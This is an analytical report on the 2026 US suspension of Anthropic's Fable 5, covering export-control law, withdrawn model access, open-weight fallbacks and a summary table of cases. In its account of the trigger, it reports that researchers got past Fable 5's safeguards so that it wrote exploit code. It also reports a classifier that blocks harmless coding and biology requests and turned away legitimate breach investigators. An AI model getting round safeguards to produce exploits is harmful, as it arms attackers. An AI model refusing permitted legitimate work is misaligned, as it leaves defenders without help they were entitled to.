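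According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using both models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for Americans too. Its older models stayed online. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

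Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, without publishing anything, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, and novel to treat a customer's remote use of a model as an export.

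Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, explains why export rules fit remote use badly. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress is now considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks this power now.

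Commerce could reply that customers can distil a model from its answers, so access amounts to release. The essay's counterexample is object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rules on releases to foreigners exclude it, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Lawfare, writing before the letter was published, was more willing to believe that the department had a plausible legal framework. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

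The order worked because only Anthropic and its cloud partners had the weights. If Anthropic had published them, the letter could have stopped Anthropic's own service but not other people from running their copies. The regulations also exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely. An earlier American rule, announced in January 2025 and rescinded that May, would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but only closed ones.

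#### What set it off

Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, rents it chips and sells Claude, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration complained that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

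Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit. If so, the suspension took Fable 5 away from everybody else without keeping these capabilities from attackers, who could download Kimi K2.7. Commey's model predicts this result whenever adversaries already have a substitute.

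Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. The government's concern was reasonable because safeguards are the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a broader way around them would have given the public hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners.

#### How access returned, and what users lost

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models, staff to work with and computing capacity for their research. These commitments gave the government more influence over later releases, even though it had lifted the controls.

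Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. These go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic notifies the user. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about restricted coding and blocked questions in basic biology. They can't go back to the June version, which they could do if they had downloaded its weights.

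It is difficult to say how much harm the 18 days without access did. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers still had Opus 4.8. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey cite a report that businesses which had already built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. Customers who used the models through the large cloud providers lost access at the same moment. Using several providers gave no protection because the order bound Anthropic itself.

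Open-weight developers quickly offered alternatives. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists four open models, from Cohere, Moonshot and Z.ai, that companies could use before Fable 5 returned. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out within days of the suspension. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the model ranked behind Fable 5 but ahead of every Opus model in one website-coding contest, and ahead of Fable 5 in a design contest. It also built a web page for 6 cents, compared with 49 cents for Opus 4.8. On the broader Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 was nine points behind Fable 5.

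The number of customers who switched is unclear, but Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway stayed high throughout, so most of its customers there probably used an older Claude model or waited.

### Release to chosen organisations

Anthropic had already restricted a model on its own initiative. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had autonomously found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. It gave the model to selected organisations, known as Glasswing partners, instead of putting it on general sale. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so three of the largest owners of AI chips also had privileged access to Anthropic's models.

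After 12 June, Anthropic could no longer choose the partners alone. The US government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other American partners and all foreign ones. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the suspension hurt defenders of computer systems, although the government meant it to stop attackers.

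OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and called the restriction a short-term step. Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. OpenAI later sold GPT-5.6 Sol more widely, including through Vercel's gateway.

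GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and OpenAI restricted its hacking functions more than the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a launch first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the full functions to a small group of testers but plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

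In both companies' releases, the general abilities reached ordinary customers much sooner than the hacking abilities. Fable 5 came out about two months after Mythos Preview. Organisations that weren't on Anthropic's list in April could download a comparable, though probably weaker, model only after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. A bank that wanted to find faults in its own systems before attackers did would have needed the model during those four months, even though that is a short monopoly by most standards.

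### Companies that drop customers

Cursor makes a popular AI coding program that lets users choose among models from several developers. After Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice in late August 2026 that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. That gave users about eleven weeks' warning, whereas Fable 5's users had none. OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor its future models, beginning with Astra. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* notes that the date could still change.

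OpenAI argued that it couldn't trust Musk's companies to respect its terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk had admitted in court that xAI, now part of SpaceX, distilled OpenAI's models to train its own. The two companies also compete directly. A closed developer can therefore cut off a customer when a rival buys it, even if the product's users have done nothing wrong.

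The damage to Cursor was probably small. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic and that he was negotiating with OpenAI. Within hours, Anthropic offered more capacity for Claude. Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, so it has its own reasons to help. Users could also enter their own OpenAI key for chat and some agent work, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents or Cursor's command-line tool.

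In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic indefinitely cut off access for firms that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the firm operates, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore lost access too. Firms that lost access can use Chinese open-weight models instead.

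Open weights let customers keep using a model after its supplier withdraws it, but they don't protect customers from a government order to stop. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record behind these measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, a contractor could still have downloaded them, but it might have lost its government contracts for running them.

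### Why Hugging Face's responders switched to GLM 5.2

In July 2026, investigators of the breach of Hugging Face's servers asked a commercial closed model for help. Nobody had cancelled their account, but the model's safeguards blocked their work, which was urgent and legitimate. They turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead.

Anthropic's explanation of its own safeguards helps show how this can happen, although the Indian Express report of the episode does not identify the commercial model as Claude. A classifier processes the text of a request but can't reliably identify who sent it. An investigator may paste in an attacker's code and ask how it works, as another attacker might. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

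The responders switched to GLM-5.2, which had scored less than a third as high on ExploitBench as the leading American models did with some safeguards off. A weaker model is still more useful to someone whose requests the closed model refuses. The responders' work may also have required less skill than ExploitBench tests, since working out what an attacker did is a different task from building an exploit.

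The developer of a closed model can solve this problem by approving defenders in advance. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend schemes that keep models available to security agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure, including those in allied countries, even when a government restricts general access. Such a scheme could give responders a stronger model than GLM 5.2, but it would help a large, well-known company more than a small one that doesn't realise it needs approval until it urgently needs the model.

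The responders had a good substitute because Z.ai, a Chinese company, had chosen to publish GLM 5.2 only the month before, and no one was obliged to publish another.

### How governments and developers can restrict open models

Some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that same July. Two days before the open letter that Microsoft organised, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House's science office and the Commerce Secretary on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It wanted safeguards to depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, rather than on whether its developer had published the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this argument in detail.

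It accepted stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure when a company in an adversary's jurisdiction runs or controls the model. It saw no reason to apply them when an American company runs published weights on its own machines and sends no data abroad. The distinction seems sensible, since DeepSeek can read and cut off requests to its own service but not to a copy on an American hospital's server, though the copy might still have hidden faults.

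The association also pointed out, as reassurance, that most people reach frontier-scale models through cloud and inference companies even when the weights are public, and that these companies can check customers, keep logs and limit use. But a government could also order these companies to stop hosting a published model. In a survey cited in the letter, nearly half of the responding Y Combinator start-ups ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosts or on their own hardware. After such an order, those that relied on hosts would lose access almost as abruptly as Fable 5's users did.

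American companies kept selling access to Chinese models that summer despite the debate, and use of open-weight models on Vercel's gateway kept growing into September. Official pressure continued in other forms. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company's blog, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory. China's foreign ministry called the American accusations a smear. An advisory doesn't ban the use of a model, but it might still lead a cautious bank to drop one.

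Sanctions would be a stronger measure, but their reach is uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Treasury's powers cover dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, and its sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. However, Congress has exempted "informational materials" from these powers, and a court might decide that published weights qualify. Another possible basis is a presidential order on foreign technology in American networks. According to the essay, that order is a poor fit for Fable 5 because it is meant to restrict imports. By the same reasoning, it would fit a Chinese model better.

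Licences could make sanctions more effective, now that Moonshot and Alibaba attach restrictive terms to their largest models. If a licence requires hosts to sign an agreement with the developer, a host banned from dealing with the developer cannot lawfully run the model. Copies of the weights would remain on thousands of disks, but large companies would avoid them, so the ban would reduce large-scale hosting much more than private use.

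A developer can also stop publishing its models' weights. Meta replaced its open-weight Llama 4 in April 2026 with the closed Muse Spark. In August it partly reversed course by releasing an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, as the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026) reports. People who had downloaded Llama still had it, but those who had expected Meta to keep supplying an open frontier model had to wait or switch, and by then the best alternatives were Chinese.

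### Open weights as insurance

Woodward and Rogoyski ask what the Fable 5 suspension means for countries without a frontier developer. They conclude that a government can withdraw a commercial model at any time, without notice and usually without compensation for the customer. The French president similarly warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

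Almost no such country can afford to train a competing model, because costs at the frontier keep growing. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to concentrate on inference. They recommend contracts with at least two suppliers, preferably one in each of the countries that produce frontier models, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. The government should store the weights itself and own enough hardware to run them, since a foreign power can close a download site or a hosted service as easily as an API. It should also practise switching to the fallback. If access were suspended again, its hospitals and security agencies would still have a model, though a weaker one.

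They estimate that this inference capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 cost about $4.6 million a year at the Hugging Face rental rate, so $50 million would rent about eleven such clusters for a year. At vLLM's highest reported speed, those clusters could produce around 120 billion tokens a day. At a tenth of that speed, they would produce 12 billion, about a quarter of what AT&T alone uses. Such a budget could protect a government's most important services but not a whole economy.

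Keeping backup hardware idle is expensive for a private company. Suppose a company expects to lose its closed model for 18 days every other year, or an average of nine days a year. A $4.6 million cluster used only on those days pays for itself only if each day without AI would otherwise cost the company more than about $510,000. Few companies lose that much. Most would do better to open an account with a host of open-weight models, or to use the cluster every day and keep the closed model for hard tasks. A hosted account costs almost nothing until the company needs it, but the closed model's other customers may all want the same chips on the same day.

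Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge weaknesses in using open-weight models as a fallback. Anyone can remove a model's safeguards, its origins may raise security questions, and its developer may keep the next version closed. They also note that open-weight models remain far behind closed ones in hacking, which matters for national defence. If the United States restricts which Chinese models its companies and allies may use, one government will control both the closed service and the fallback. China could also restrict its developers' future releases.

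Hardware is another weakness. A European government that runs a Chinese model domestically will probably use American chips, and Washington could refuse to license more of them.

The paper compares the suspension with two earlier episodes. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the mathematics and software spread anyway, and the government had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. Published weights spread similarly, but encryption ran on any computer, while K3 needs a cluster. The United States also once degraded the civilian GPS signal and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems, even though Europe was an ally. Countries may respond to frontier AI in the same way, but a navigation system stays useful for decades, while a frontier model falls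 behind within months.

Commerce backed down within three weeks, so the events of June 2026 may have been an aberration. Woodward and Rogoyski argue, however, that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, and they point to the new arrangements for official review before release. Their argument is plausible, but they acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case.

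### The limits of case evidence

These cases became known because something went wrong. A closed service that runs without interruption for two years doesn't make the news, nor does a company that tries an open-weight fallback, finds it too weak and returns to Claude. The cases show who can withdraw a model, but customers can't use them to estimate how likely that is in any given year.

They also lack a comparison group. To measure the effect of the Fable 5 suspension, a researcher could compare how much output changed over the next 18 days in teams that had moved to Fable 5 by 12 June and in similar teams that still used Opus 4.8. To find out whether open weights helped, the researcher would have to split the first group into teams with and without a tested open-weight fallback. Even this comparison would tend to overstate the benefit of open weights, because teams that prepare a fallback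 are probably better organised in other ways. Much of the detail about the suspension also comes from Anthropic, a party to the dispute.

| Case | Who decided | Who lost access | For how long | Substitute | How much weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned customers of Anthropic | Anthropic | firms more than half owned from China or other places it doesn't serve | since September 2025 | Chinese open-weight models | roughly three to seven months behind in most tests |
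| Anthropic's products in US government work | the president and the Secretary of War | federal agencies; defence contractors | from February and March 2026, with no end date | other suppliers | not measured |
| Meta's switch from Llama to Muse Spark | Meta | people waiting for an open successor to Llama 4 | April to August 2026 | Chinese open-weight models, then Muse Glimmer | probably not weaker than Llama |
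| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department, for foreigners; Anthropic, for everyone else | all users | about 18 days in June 2026 | Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.2 nine points lower on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Claude Mythos 5 | the same | Glasswing partners | two weeks for approved US organisations, longer for others | GPT-5.5 | 41 on ExploitBench, against 57 for the earlier Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.6 at launch | OpenAI, at the government's request | customers not on the approved list | a short period from 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | not measured |
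| Hugging Face's responders | developer of a closed model, through its safeguards | investigators of the July 2026 breach | during the investigation | GLM 5.2 | 24% on ExploitBench, against 76% for leading US models with some safeguards off |
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions | OpenAI | everyone outside a small group of testers | from September 2026 | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 | not measured |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | OpenAI | Cursor's users | future models from August 2026, the rest from 12 November (proposed) | Claude, or the user's own OpenAI key | the key works for chat and some agents only |
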